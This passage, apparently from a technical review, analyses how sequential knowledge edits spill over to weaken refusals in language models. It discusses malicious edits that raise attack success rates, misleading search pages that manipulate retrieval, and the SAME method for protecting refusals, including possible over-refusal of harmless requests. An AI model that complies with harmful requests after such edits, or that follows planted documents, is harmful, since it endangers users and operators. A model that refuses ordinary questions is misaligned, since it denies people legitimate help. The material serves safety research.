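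For the random-noise control, Anand added noise to the layers that the editor had changed, matching the size of the edit in each layer. The AURC barely moved, so the size of the edits alone does not explain the result. But random noise spreads over many directions that have little effect on the output. Here it did almost no damage of any kind, so this control can't show whether the editors had a specific effect or just did more general damage.

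Anand therefore increased the noise in five steps. The strongest noise reduced the MMLU score to 0.3725 but raised the AURC by only 0.088, less than either editor did. In a separate comparison, noise that lowered the MMLU score to 0.565 left the spread of A on false claims much larger than MEMIT did (a difference in relative spread of 0.37, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.45). The noise did reproduce most of MEMIT's shift toward the passages (+1.25 against +1.69), so a greater tendency to follow documents may be a common result of damage, while the loss of spread seems more specific to editing.

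Perplexity complicates the argument for gentle LoRA. It almost tripled, from 9.80 to 28.96, so the model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text even though it answered the same share of exam questions correctly. Noise that raised perplexity to 25.97 produced about four-fifths of the harm. Anand correctly replies that this noise also ruined the MMLU score, but the gentle LoRA model was clearly damaged in some way. MEMIT is better evidence because its perplexity rose only to 11.49.

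Another control trains each edited fact toward the answer for a different fact. If these scrambled edits did as much harm as ordinary ones, the meaning of the edits would not matter. With a more aggressive version of LoRA, 100 scrambled edits reduced the spread about as much as 100 ordinary edits did (to 0.45 for scrambled and 0.49 for ordinary). Anand concluded that the aggressive version's result came from fine-tuning in general and removed it from the main findings. At 1,000 edits, the scrambled answers damaged the model too badly for the control to be useful. Anand lists no scrambled run for gentle LoRA, so fine-tuning in general could explain that result too.

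The last control tests whether editing only made the model less sure of everything by the same factor. It adjusts the unedited model with a single temperature until its confidence matches the edited model's. The change in AURC is also evidence against that explanation, since uniform scaling would have left the AURC unchanged.

### How far the result extends

Only 174 of the 500 candidate facts qualified for the main test, because the unedited model had to answer correctly and confidently with three different prompts for each fact. The results may not apply to facts a model knows less well, and a search helps most with those facts.

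AURC still rose when Anand varied the test. With gentle LoRA, the increase was 0.118 on test facts that shared neither subject nor relation with the edits, 0.135 on rephrased questions and 0.074 on ZsRE, though only 66 ZsRE facts were suitable. The noise control stayed below 0.002 in each case.

On a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the size of the effect varied widely. Gentle LoRA raised the AURC by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149 in three runs that differed only in the order of the same 1,000 edits. Anand concludes that the effect exists on Mistral but does not estimate its size. The headline figure of 0.107 for Qwen deserves the same caution because it appears to come from a single order. For MEMIT on Qwen, Anand reports two orders, which gave similar rises (0.102 and 0.107).

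As in the tests of refusals, nearly all the edits were false, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with true ones.

### Accuracy with retrieved documents

All the measurements so far compare the probabilities of two fixed answers. Anand also had the models generate their own answers using documents from a search. For every test fact, the search collection held a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, plus 600 irrelevant documents. The search ran once, and every model received the same three documents for a given question.

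The unedited model answered 103 of 174 questions correctly (59.2%). After 1,000 edits, it answered 82 correctly (47.1%) with gentle LoRA and 79 (45.4%) with MEMIT. If the answers were independent samples, the two falls would be about 2.3 and 2.6 standard errors. They are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the evidence against chance is weaker than it is for the largest increases in unsafe answers.

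The test was deliberately harsh because each question came with all three of its competing documents, two of which were always wrong. The unedited model had answered these questions correctly without any documents, but got four in ten wrong with them. Ordinary search results would rarely conflict this much, so the loss of accuracy would probably be smaller.

Gentle LoRA had shifted the model away from passages and toward its own memory. That should have protected it from misleading documents, because the unedited model knew the test facts. It is hard to explain why accuracy still fell almost as far as it did with MEMIT. The two-answer test may not capture everything that happens when a model has several documents and writes freely.

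Anand reports that ranking five versions of the model by their rise in AURC gave the correct order of accuracy with documents. This can't hold for every pair, because gentle LoRA had both a slightly larger rise than MEMIT and slightly higher accuracy. The difference is tiny, and AURC may still help identify badly damaged models.

It is less helpful for judging individual answers. In pairs of one fact that failed with documents and one that didn't, it ranked the failed fact as more doubtful 70% of the time for gentle LoRA, where guessing would give 50%. For MEMIT it did so 51% of the time, and the model's confidence before editing predicted failures better (60%). An operator could learn that a model edited with MEMIT had become unreliable, but not which of its answers to distrust.

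### Abstention, false documents and refusals

Many systems depend for their safety on giving no answer when confidence is low. A medical service, for example, might answer routine questions about doses automatically and refer doubtful ones to a pharmacist. If editing makes the model confident in more of its errors, more wrong doses reach patients, even if overall accuracy hardly changes. Raising the confidence threshold would not reliably help, because the most confident decisions were among those that got worse.

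Someone can also influence the answers of any system that uses search by placing a misleading page where the search will find it. A model that has become worse at rejecting such pages after editing is easier to manipulate, even if the edits changed only a list of birthplaces. The opposite shift can also be harmful, since a model that relies on what it learned in training may ignore a genuine safety warning issued later.

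None of this measures refusals. Anand's questions are harmless, and the main test offers only two short answers, neither a refusal. Anand chose that format partly because editing can change how often a model refuses, which would have been hard to separate from how it weighs evidence. A rise in AURC therefore doesn't imply a rise in the attack success rate, and a model that still refuses every harmful request could have become much worse at judging documents. Nobody appears to have measured both refusals and the weighing of evidence on the same edited model, so an operator who depends on both has to test for each.

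## Why edits reach behaviour nobody edited, and which methods do it most

Some of the harmless edits in these experiments changed how models handled crimes and search results, though none of the edits concerned either. This is probably because a transformer passes every token of every prompt through the matrices that the edits change. An edit can therefore alter the output for any text, and the size of the change depends on how much the text's keys overlap with the key of the edited fact.

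### How one edit moves other outputs

Suppose an editor wants a layer to return its current output plus a vector r when it receives the key k. The simplest weight change that does this is

Δ = r kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying Δ by k gives r. Multiplying it by another key k′ gives r times (kᵀk′)/(kᵀk). If the two keys have the same length, this fraction is c, the cosine of the angle between them. An edit that moves the output at k by r then moves the output at k′ by c times r, where c is 1 if the keys point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

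With c = 0.05, one edit has little effect on k′. The total effect of 2,000 such edits depends on whether they cancel. If their signs are random, the total grows with the square root of the number of edits and comes to about 0.05 × √2,000 = 2.2 times r, the correction that rewrites one fact. If they all point the same way, it comes to 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 times r.

Real edits probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of each correction points in a direction common to all the edits, the rest is random, and every cosine is +0.05. The common parts then add up to 10 r and the random parts to about 2.2 r. Over a long series of edits, a small shared component can therefore matter more than the random parts.

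Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured this spillover in small models they had trained on invented facts about 200 entities. They edited single facts with ROME and recorded how far each edit moved the layer's output for other facts. The output moved more for facts with the same subject than for facts with only the same relation, but the difference was sometimes small. In one 24-layer model, the average shifts were 5.9 and 4.7. Yet that model kept its original answer for only 17% of the same-subject facts, compared with 99.8% of the same-relation facts.

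A threshold could explain this, if small shifts don't change an answer until they grow large enough. If refusals work the same way, spillover could build up over a thousand edits before any refusal fails. That would fit the late rises in unsafe answers, but nothing in these small models resembles a refusal.

The calculation is also much simpler than real editing. ROME and MEMIT give more weight to directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so an overlap there causes more spillover than an equal overlap in a common direction. The size of r also varies from edit to edit. Most editing methods change several layers, and the effects of those changes do not simply add up. Anand saved the changes that 1,000 MEMIT edits made to five layers and applied them in different combinations. All five together reduced the spread of the model's preferences between memory and documents to 0.62 of its original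 size. Four of the five reduced it to between 0.79 and 0.85, and a single layer's change left it almost the same (0.97 to 1.03). A calculation for one layer can therefore badly understate the joint effect.

### AlphaEdit's guarantee

To keep AlphaEdit's changes from spilling over onto old knowledge, Fang and colleagues restrict them to directions perpendicular to every key in K₀, the Wikipedia sample. Because K₀ has 100,000 columns, they look for such directions in the smaller square matrix K₀K₀ᵀ. The result is the same, because for any direction u

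uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖²

and the right-hand side is zero only if u is perpendicular to every column of K₀.

The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ form a set of perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue measures how much the protected keys use that direction. The editor collects the eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix Û and computes P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying any protected key by P gives zero, so

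(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

The layer's outputs for the protected keys stay exactly the same, however large Δ is and however many edits follow.

Spillover remains possible for other keys. The first edit in a series changes the output at another key k′ by (kᵀPk′)/(kᵀPk) times the change at the edited key k. This is the same kind of fraction as before, but it uses only the parts of the keys that remain after the projection.

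### Where the guarantee fails

In practice, a large sample of ordinary text uses every direction at least slightly, so no eigenvalue is exactly zero and an exact null space would leave no room for edits. AlphaEdit therefore counts directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 as part of the null space. A weight change restricted to these directions can still alter the outputs for the protected keys by up to √0.01, or a tenth, of its own size (‖ΔK₀‖ ≤ 0.1‖Δ‖). This is negligible for one small edit, but the accumulated change grows over a series of edits.

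*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured this leakage over 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B. With AlphaEdit, the leakage grew steadily and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no projection. AlphaEdit had dropped the penalty on changes to the protected outputs as unnecessary. The paper's own editor, also called BetaEdit, keeps the projection and restores that penalty. It also extends the projection to the keys of earlier edits and recomputes P every 1,000 edits. On LLaMA3, BetaEdit still had an efficacy of 89.0% after 5,000 CounterFact edits. Removing either the penalty or the extended projection reduced efficacy to zero.

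A more accurate null space would still protect only what the Wikipedia sample contains, and the keys of harmful requests may have large components in directions that AlphaEdit lets edits change. BetaEdit adds the keys of edited facts, which doesn't close this gap.

The projection might even increase an edit's effect on unusual text. Suppose P leaves a fifth of the length of an edited fact's key, because the fact resembles Wikipedia, and two-fifths of the length of a harmful request's key, because the request does not. If the remaining parts have a cosine of 0.05, the request's output moves 0.05 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.10 times as much as the edited fact's, twice as far as it would if those parts were equally long. This could help explain why AlphaEdit weakened Llama's refusals more than the other editors did at 2,000 edits. The explanation is conjecture until someone compares the projected keys of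 facts and harmful requests in the same model.

### AlphaEdit in other researchers' hands

Suresh and Hariharan reran the published AlphaEdit code and confirmed its main editing scores. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, they measured an efficacy of 99.3% and a specificity of 69.0%, close to the original 98.9% and 67.9%. General ability also held up over the first 3,000 edits. Beyond about 5,000 edits, several of the model's test scores declined steadily, and its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

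Suresh and Hariharan's editing scores for longer series are harder to interpret. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% on all four models they tested, which is what random answers would give. By 10,000 edits, it had recovered to 69.4% on Llama3-8B and 97.8% on GPT-J. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery was real or came from a fault in the evaluation. The BetaEdit results suggest a fault. In those results, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 95.9% on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, even though the researchers made the edits one at a time, which is harder on a model than making them in batches of 100.

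The replication also found that AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two newer model families. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in architecture are the cause. Gemma-2, for example, rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the hidden state, so a weight change no longer has the effect that AlphaEdit calculated. The Phi-3 result is weaker evidence about AlphaEdit, because even the unedited model preferred the true answer only about half the time, no better than guessing, which suggests a problem with the test.

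Edited models in the replication also wrote incoherent text, even after only 2,000 edits. A bug in the text-generation code caused part of the problem. Replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited models, but the edited models still wrote incoherently, and the researchers could not establish why. If editing was the cause, AlphaEdit does damage that its efficacy and specificity scores do not reveal.

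Wang and colleagues found a different weakness in AlphaEdit. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, specificity was 65.2% with AlphaEdit and 82.0% with MEMIT, the reverse of what AlphaEdit's projection should achieve. In the original AlphaEdit paper, Fang and colleagues reported higher specificity for AlphaEdit (67.9%) than for MEMIT (51.6%) after 2,000 edits to LLaMA3.

The two studies disagree mainly about MEMIT. After 2,000 edits, its efficacy was 65.7% in the original paper, so it had probably begun to collapse, but Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. AlphaEdit's efficacy was about 99% in both studies.

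The disagreement may come from whether MEMIT included a term that protects earlier edits. Liu and colleagues found that their own editor collapsed on LLaMA3 within 2,000 edits without such a term, but kept an efficacy of 95.6% with it. They also prove that the term keeps the total weight change smaller when edits do not pull against each other, which helps explain why it preserves general ability too. Some of AlphaEdit's reported advantage may therefore come from protecting earlier edits rather than from the null-space projection. Batch size or another setting could also explain the disagreement.

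### Which editors make models collapse

ROME fails earliest. Singh (2026) reports in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* that ROME's retention of earlier edits and its locality both fell to zero within 25 sequential edits on GPT-2-XL, and that the same collapse occurred on GPT-J. MEMIT kept both scores at 1.0 on GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint. These figures are from a single author's logs, but they agree with earlier evidence that ROME was already degrading GPT-J at 32 edits. ROME changes only one layer, so that layer has to take the full change for every edit.

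MEMIT and AlphaEdit can't be ranked so simply. The table gives MMLU scores after 1,000 CounterFact edits. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3, Qwen3 and the larger Qwen2.5, while Anand tested Mistral and the smaller Qwen2.5. Where Anand ran the same edits in three different orders, the table gives the range of scores.

| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.57 |
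| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.25 to 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.24 | not tested |

MMLU accuracy fell to 0.25, which is chance on its four-option questions, both when AlphaEdit edited the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and when MEMIT edited Mistral, even though edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, neither editor did noticeably more harm than the other. Specificity was also similar on that model, at 83.7% with AlphaEdit and 82.1% with MEMIT, so the weakness on Llama does not extend to every model.

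Anand's AlphaEdit results also seem to depend on batch size. After 1,000 edits, the model scored 0.58 with batches of 200 and 0.23 with batches of 50. Each score comes from one run, and changing only the order of the edits could move it by more than 0.25, so the effect of batch size is uncertain. Anand also estimated the protected directions from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection.

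In theory, fewer, larger updates should do less damage. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derived upper bounds on the size of the edited weights. The bound grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores earlier ones, logarithmically if the editor protects earlier ones, and not at all if the editor solves for all the edits jointly. In their experiment on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, whereas joint editing still worked at 10,000. The facts came from the same data set, so the content of the edits alone can't explain the failures.

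They also give a formula for applying edits one at a time that produces the same weights as joint editing. With it, an operator would not have to wait for a large batch, although rounding errors can build up over a long series of edits. However, upper bounds describe the worst case, and a small weight change in a direction that matters for refusals could still do harm.

The facts being edited also make a difference. Liu and colleagues measured efficacy after 5,000 edits, made one at a time, with two data sets. Efficacy here is the percentage of edits for which the new answer is the model's top prediction.

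| | CounterFact: Qwen3-4B | CounterFact: GPT-J | CounterFact: LLaMA3-8B | ZsRE: Qwen3-4B | ZsRE: GPT-J | ZsRE: LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 85.3 | 74.5 | 87.1 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 95.9 | 0 | 89.1 | 96.5 | 84.2 |
| PMET | 82.0 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| RECT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PRUNE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 90.3 | 96.6 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 97.4 |

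With CounterFact, AlphaEdit was far better than MEMIT on GPT-J but useless on the two newer models. With ZsRE, it held up on all three models. RECT and PRUNE failed in every case, but this test ran them without any protection for earlier edits, which MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET all had. The comparison therefore doesn't show that limiting the weight change after each edit is ineffective in itself.

BetaEdit came first in every column. Its creators ran the comparison and reported editing scores and MMLU, but not refusals. An editor that keeps a model working for longer could still weaken its refusals, so an operator can't choose a safe editor from these scores alone.

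### Damage to the relations between facts

The calculation with k and k′ treats each fact as a separate entry in a table. A model may also store facts in a shared structure that lets it infer facts that weren't in its training text. For example, if its representations of siblings reflect their common parent, changing one child's parent can disturb what it infers about the others.

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (ICML 2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on a small, structured world of linked facts. Editing one fact also changed the representations of entities that the edit did not concern, and it distorted the geometric pattern that the model used to infer new facts. They call this distortion representation shattering, and the more severe it was, the more the model's accuracy fell. They found the same effect in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

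Nishi and colleagues' account helps explain how a small change can do widespread damage, since many answers may depend on one pattern. A similar pattern might separate requests a model should refuse from those it should answer, and editing might distort it. Applying the account to refusals is speculative, because Nishi and colleagues studied factual recall and reasoning.

### Spillover onto harmful requests

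Three explanations for the lost refusals seem plausible, and more than one may be true. The most direct is that edits change the layer outputs for the tokens in harmful requests, so later layers receive different inputs and the model no longer refuses.

If this is right, the outputs for those tokens should move further as the edits accumulate, and refusals should weaken even in a model that still does well on exams. Edits whose keys overlap more with those of harmful requests should do more damage. Protecting the keys of refused questions should prevent much of this damage. SAME, the editor by Wang and colleagues, adds such questions to the protected set.

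A test by Liu and colleagues supports the general idea that overlapping keys cause damage. They took each key at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", instead of at the end of the subject's name. After 300 edits to LLaMA3, efficacy was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% for the usual method, and the MMLU score was 49.5%, compared with 60.1%. After 2,000 edits, the model had collapsed, whereas the usual method still gave an MMLU score of 59.8%.

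That test covered only facts and exam questions, so it is still a conjecture that the keys of harmless facts overlap enough with those of harmful requests, and in directions that affect refusal. The attack success rate can't show this because it measures only the final answer. Researchers would need to measure the layer outputs for harmful requests before and after editing, and check whether the requests with the largest shifts are the ones the model stops refusing.

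### General damage

A simpler possibility is that the edits weaken the model's abilities in general, including its ability to refuse. If so, refusals should weaken at about the same point as exam scores and fluency, and random noise that lowers exam scores as much as the edits do should also weaken refusals. The attack success rate might eventually fall in a badly damaged model, because gibberish counts as safe.

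The strongest support comes from Suresh and Hariharan, who tested Llama3-8B on a version of XSTest that also includes unsafe prompts. The model's score stayed stable until about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits and then fell sharply, and its BoolQ and MMLU scores declined in the same part of the edit series. Because the XSTest score combines safe and unsafe prompts, it does not show whether the model answered more unsafe prompts or refused more safe ones. AlphaEdit's damage to Qwen3-4B also fits, since that model had already lost much of its general ability after 1,000 edits.

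General damage is a less convincing explanation for the rise in unsafe answers on Llama. Wang and colleagues found this rise after 1,500 and 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, well before the decline in general ability that Suresh and Hariharan observed. If the two setups are comparable, refusals weakened before general ability did. But the edited models in the replication wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, so they may have had other damage that their good exam scores didn't reflect.

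Anand's noise controls, used to study how models weigh evidence, also give some reason to doubt that general damage is the explanation. A similar test for refusals would add enough noise to a model to match the edited model's loss of ability, then ask it a set of harmful questions.

### A habit of answering directly

Edits may also teach a model to answer immediately. The new answers differ, but every edit favours a short, definite answer over refusing or expressing doubt. The weight changes might therefore share a component, which would add up over a long series of edits while the rest partly cancels out.

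On this account, an edited model should answer more questions of every kind. It should comply with more harmful requests, refuse fewer harmless ones that sound sensitive, and respond "I don't know" less often. Edits that insert a refusal or a cautious answer should have the opposite effect.

Fifty of the malicious edits by Wang and colleagues led to far more than 50 additional unsafe answers from Llama, which shows that a tendency to comply can spread. The simple calculation makes this less surprising, because 50 corrections that all point the same way add up to 2.5 r when c = 0.05, slightly more than 2,000 corrections with random signs. In the bias tests by Chen and colleagues, edits that replaced "unknown" with a definite answer also made definite answers more common on other questions.

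All of those edits trained the model in the behaviour that later spread. A harmless edit that names a birthplace doesn't replace a refusal, because the unedited model would have answered the question anyway. It is conjecture that such an edit still pushes the model toward compliance. The 1,000-edit results don't clearly support this, since question-and-answer edits from ZsRE did not raise the attack success rate measurably more than unfinished statements from CounterFact did.

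A fairer test would be to write the same facts into two copies of a model, using bare answers in one and answers that begin by expressing doubt in the other. The keys would be the same in both copies, so if the weight changes were also about the same size, a difference in refusals would suggest that the form of the answers was responsible.

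## An editing method that protects refusals

In response to their own findings, Wang and colleagues propose SAME (Safety-Aware Model Editing). It protects the keys of harmful requests to keep edits from spilling over onto them and weakening refusals. It also adds a push away from answering, to counter any small push toward answering that edits share. In most other respects, SAME works like AlphaEdit.

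### One harmful question, two instructions

SAME needs an estimate of how a model's hidden state differs between refusing and complying. To get one, Wang and colleagues give the model the same harmful question twice, once after telling it to refuse anything harmful and once after telling it that it "MUST WRITE A RESPONSE". They keep the question only if the model refuses in one case and complies in the other. They record the hidden state at the last layer they edit (layer 8 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layer 10 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct), calling it x when the model complies and y when it refuses.

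The question is the same both times, so its topic should largely cancel out of the difference y − x. But the two instructions are worded differently, so some of the difference may come from their wording and have nothing to do with refusal.

Wang and colleagues used 3,000 such pairs, with questions from the BeaverTails test set. That set has only 3,021 question-and-answer pairs, so either almost all of them passed the filter or the researchers used some questions more than once.

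They then fit a linear map T(x) = Ax + b that predicts the refusing state from the complying one, by making Σ‖yᵢ − T(xᵢ)‖² as small as possible. This is ordinary linear regression, with the solution

A = [Σ(yᵢ − m_y)(xᵢ − m_x)ᵀ] [Σ(xᵢ − m_x)(xᵢ − m_x)ᵀ]⁻¹, b = m_y − A m_x

where m_x and m_y are the averages of the complying and refusing states. The solution printed in the paper is wrong because it swaps x and y. It divides by the spread of y instead of x, and sets b = m_x − A m_y, which is the formula for predicting the complying state from the refusing one.

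The swap reverses the direction of the shift. Suppose one entry of the hidden state averages 2 when the model complies and 5 when it refuses, and A is 1. The correct formula gives b = 3 and moves a complying state from 2 to 5. The printed one gives b = −3 and moves it from 2 to −1, away from refusal. SAME is unlikely to have made models safer with its direction reversed, so the error is probably in the paper and not in the code.

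### The safety direction and the new value

For any hidden state h, the safety direction is the direction in which T moves it, scaled to length 1:

d(h) = (T(h) − h) / ‖T(h) − h‖

SAME computes this direction for the prompt it is editing, such as "Pierre Curie's field of work is". But Wang and colleagues fitted T only to harmful questions, so its output for a harmless prompt may not mean much. If T hardly changes the model's state for such a prompt, the direction could be mostly noise, and the scaling would still give it full length.

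Like other locate-then-edit methods, SAME searches for a change δ to the hidden state that makes the model give the new answer. It adds a reward for moving in the safety direction, and maximises

log P(o* | s, r) + α⟨δ, d(h)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how far δ moves along d(h). Wang and colleagues set α to 0.05 for Llama and 0.02 for the two Qwen models. With α = 0.05, moving two units in the safety direction counts as much as making the new answer about 10% more probable. SAME then divides the change among the edited layers the same way MEMIT does.

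### Protecting refused questions

AlphaEdit's projection P protects keys from a Wikipedia sample. SAME's projection, written Pₛ here, also protects keys from harmful questions in the BeaverTails training set that the unedited model answers safely. For each layer, SAME combines both sets of keys in one covariance matrix and restricts the weight change to directions that neither set uses much.

The protection is approximate, as it is in AlphaEdit. In their work on BetaEdit, Liu and colleagues found growing leakage in AlphaEdit, but nobody seems to have measured it for SAME. Wang and colleagues also don't state how many refused questions they protect, or how much weight these questions have relative to the 20,000 Wikipedia samples.

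### The weight formula

SAME looks for the weight change Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔPₛ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPₛ‖² + ‖ΔPₛKₚ‖² − β⟨ΔPₛK₁, D⟩

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and target values of the new facts, Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, and the columns of D are the safety directions for the new facts. The first term writes the new facts, the second keeps the weight change small and the third protects earlier edits. The last term, which applies only in the last edited layer, rewards changes that move the output in the safety direction. The solution is

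ΔPₛ = (R + (β/2)D) K₁ᵀPₛ (K₁K₁ᵀPₛ + KₚKₚᵀPₛ + I)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

With β = 0, this is AlphaEdit's formula with a different projection, so the last term changes SAME's target from V₁ to V₁ + (β/2)D. With β = 0.5, the setting for Llama, each target in the last edited layer moves a quarter of a unit in the safety direction.

Spillover can carry part of this push from an edit about Pierre Curie to a question about explosives, and the effect can add up over thousands of edits.

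This means the safety direction can act on an unedited harmful question only through spillover the projection fails to remove. It also means the push can reach harmless questions, which might make the model refuse too often.

### Results with harmless edits

Wang and colleagues tested SAME on the same long series of CounterFact edits as the other editors. The table gives the results as percentages. Before editing, the attack success rate (ASR) was 12.3% for Llama and 9.7% for Qwen.

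| Edits | Llama: ASR | Llama: specificity | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.0 | 78.6 | 9.1 | 78.6 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 73.4 | 9.0 | 79.9 |
| 1,500 | 12.3 | 69.5 | 9.0 | 74.7 |
| 2,000 | 12.6 | 67.0 | 9.1 | 72.9 |
| 2,500 | 12.6 | 66.8 | 7.9 | 71.4 |
| 3,000 | – | – | 6.7 | 70.5 |
| 3,500 | – | – | 5.8 | 70.1 |

On Llama, the rate stayed within 0.3 points of the unedited model's. At 2,000 edits it was 8.4 points below AlphaEdit's, a difference of more than four standard errors if the test had 700 questions. The advantage over MEMIT, the least damaging of the other editors, is uncertain because at 2,500 edits it was 2.3 points, or about 1.2 standard errors.

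The evidence is stronger on Qwen. After 3,500 edits, SAME's rate was about five points below MEMIT's, a difference of 3.3 standard errors. SAME also scored slightly higher than MEMIT on efficacy, generalization and specificity, while AlphaEdit had collapsed by then.

AlphaEdit's collapse makes it harder to tell why SAME did well. After 1,000 harmless edits, Qwen scored 0.68 on MMLU with SAME and 0.47 with AlphaEdit. Protecting refused questions would not obviously preserve exam scores, so SAME may be a more stable editor on this model, and that stability could explain some of its safety advantage.

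SAME had no clear benefit in shorter series of edits because the other editors did little harm in them. After 1,000 edits to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for example, the rate was 12.1% with SAME and 11.7% with AlphaEdit.

### Costs

Facts added with SAME do not always carry over to other wordings. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen3-4B, generalization to rephrased questions was 87.8% with SAME and 94.2% with AlphaEdit. The gap was only one point on Llama with ZsRE and on each model with CounterFact. On Llama, SAME also disturbed more neighbouring facts than MEMIT did, with a specificity of 73.4% against 82.0% after 1,000 CounterFact edits.

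The extra computing time is small. Preparing Qwen3-4B took about 39 minutes on one graphics processor, with 162 seconds for the linear map and 2,163 for the projection. Each model needs this preparation only once, and not all of the time is extra, because AlphaEdit also has to compute a projection. After preparation, 100 edits took 421 seconds with SAME, 419 with AlphaEdit and 407 with MEMIT.

SAME keeps the map and the projection fixed during editing. The model's hidden states change as edits accumulate, so the map and projection may become less accurate. The results up to 3,500 edits show no sign of this, but Wang and colleagues did not test SAME on longer series of harmless edits.

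### Which part of SAME does the work?

Wang and colleagues tested how much the projection and the safety direction each contribute by removing the direction from one or both of the steps that use it. They ran this test only with 1,000 edits, 20% of which were malicious. The figures are percentages.

| | Llama: ASR | Llama: generalization | Llama: specificity | Qwen: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 54.1 | 93.6 | 66.4 | 53.6 |
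| SAME without the safety direction | 42.0 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 13.3 |
| Direction in the weight formula only | 39.4 | 93.6 | 73.1 | 12.7 |
| Direction in the choice of value only | 43.7 | 93.4 | 73.3 | 12.0 |
| Full SAME | 31.7 | 89.8 | 77.7 | 10.6 |

SAME without the safety direction is roughly AlphaEdit with refused questions added to the protected set. On Llama, this version lowered the rate by 12 points compared with AlphaEdit, and adding the safety direction lowered it by another 10. Both differences are at least four standard errors.

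Using the direction in only one of the two steps made little difference on Llama. Compared with SAME without the direction, one version's rate was 2.6 points lower and the other's was 1.7 points higher, and either gap could be chance. It is unclear why using the direction in both steps would lower the rate by ten points when using it in either one does so little. Repeated runs would show whether that drop is real.

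On Qwen, the method kept nearly all of its improvement over AlphaEdit without the safety direction. Adding the direction lowered the rate from 13.3% to 10.6%, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors. Much of the improvement over AlphaEdit may also reflect the damage AlphaEdit did to this model, since MEMIT reached 21.6% with no protection for refusals.

A stronger push did not help much. Doubling α on Llama changed the rate from 31.7% to 30.9% and lowered generalization from 89.8% to 86.5%. Doubling β instead changed the rate to 29.9% and lowered generalization to 88.3%.

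These results don't show which part of the method protects refusals during harmless editing. In the mixed series, 200 edits push the model to comply with a harmful request, and the safety direction opposes those edits on the prompts they change. An edit to a birthplace has no harmful content for the direction to oppose. The projection alone might account for the steady rate in the harmless series, or the direction might matter more in that series than in the mixed one. A direct test would repeat the 2,000 harmless edits on Llama with each part removed in turn.

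### Does the edited model refuse too much?

On Qwen, the rate fell at each of the last three measurements, and by 3,500 edits it was 3.9 points below the unedited model's, or about 2.7 standard errors. This may not be an improvement, because nothing in harmless edits should make a model better at recognising harmful requests. If spillover from the edits is gradually pushing the model toward refusal, it may be refusing more harmless requests too.

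The fall could reflect better safety, excessive refusal or more unusable answers. Wang and colleagues do not report results on harmless requests, such as those in XSTest, or an MMLU score after 3,500 edits. MMLU would not reveal excessive refusal or unusable answers anyway if it were scored only by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers. An operator should therefore check how often the edited model refuses ordinary questions before relying on SAME.

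### A near-perfect fit that proves little

Wang and colleagues report that the linear map T predicted the refusing states for 150 held-out pairs with an R² of 0.9998, meaning it accounted for 99.98% of the variation in those states. They call this strong evidence that the relation is linear.

A simple baseline, a map that returns x unchanged, is missing. The complying and refusing states come from the same question, so they may already be almost identical. If the refusing states had a variance of 1 and the average squared difference between paired states were 0.0004, returning x unchanged would give an R² of 0.9996. A map with an R² of 0.9998 would still have an average squared error of 0.0002, half the squared difference it is meant to capture.

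SAME uses only the difference T(h) − h, so the prediction error should be compared with the size of that difference. Comparing T with a fixed shift, which adds m_y − m_x to every state, would also show whether the matrix A is needed.

The reported scores are also inconsistent with each other. The normalised error on the same 150 pairs is 0.0092. If Wang and colleagues had divided by the same variance in both measures, R² would be 1 − 0.0092 = 0.9908. They must have normalised the two measures differently, and the paper doesn't explain how.

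### Harmful edits still get through

SAME reduces the damage from malicious edits, but edits still need screening. With 50 malicious edits among 1,000, Llama's ASR was 21.1% when the other edits came from CounterFact and 26.0% when they came from ZsRE. Both rates are higher than any that harmless edits alone produced on that model.

After 100 malicious edits and no others, the rate was 25.7% on Llama and 10.6% on Qwen. It had doubled on Llama and barely changed on Qwen, though Wang and colleagues describe both results as very close to those of the unedited models.

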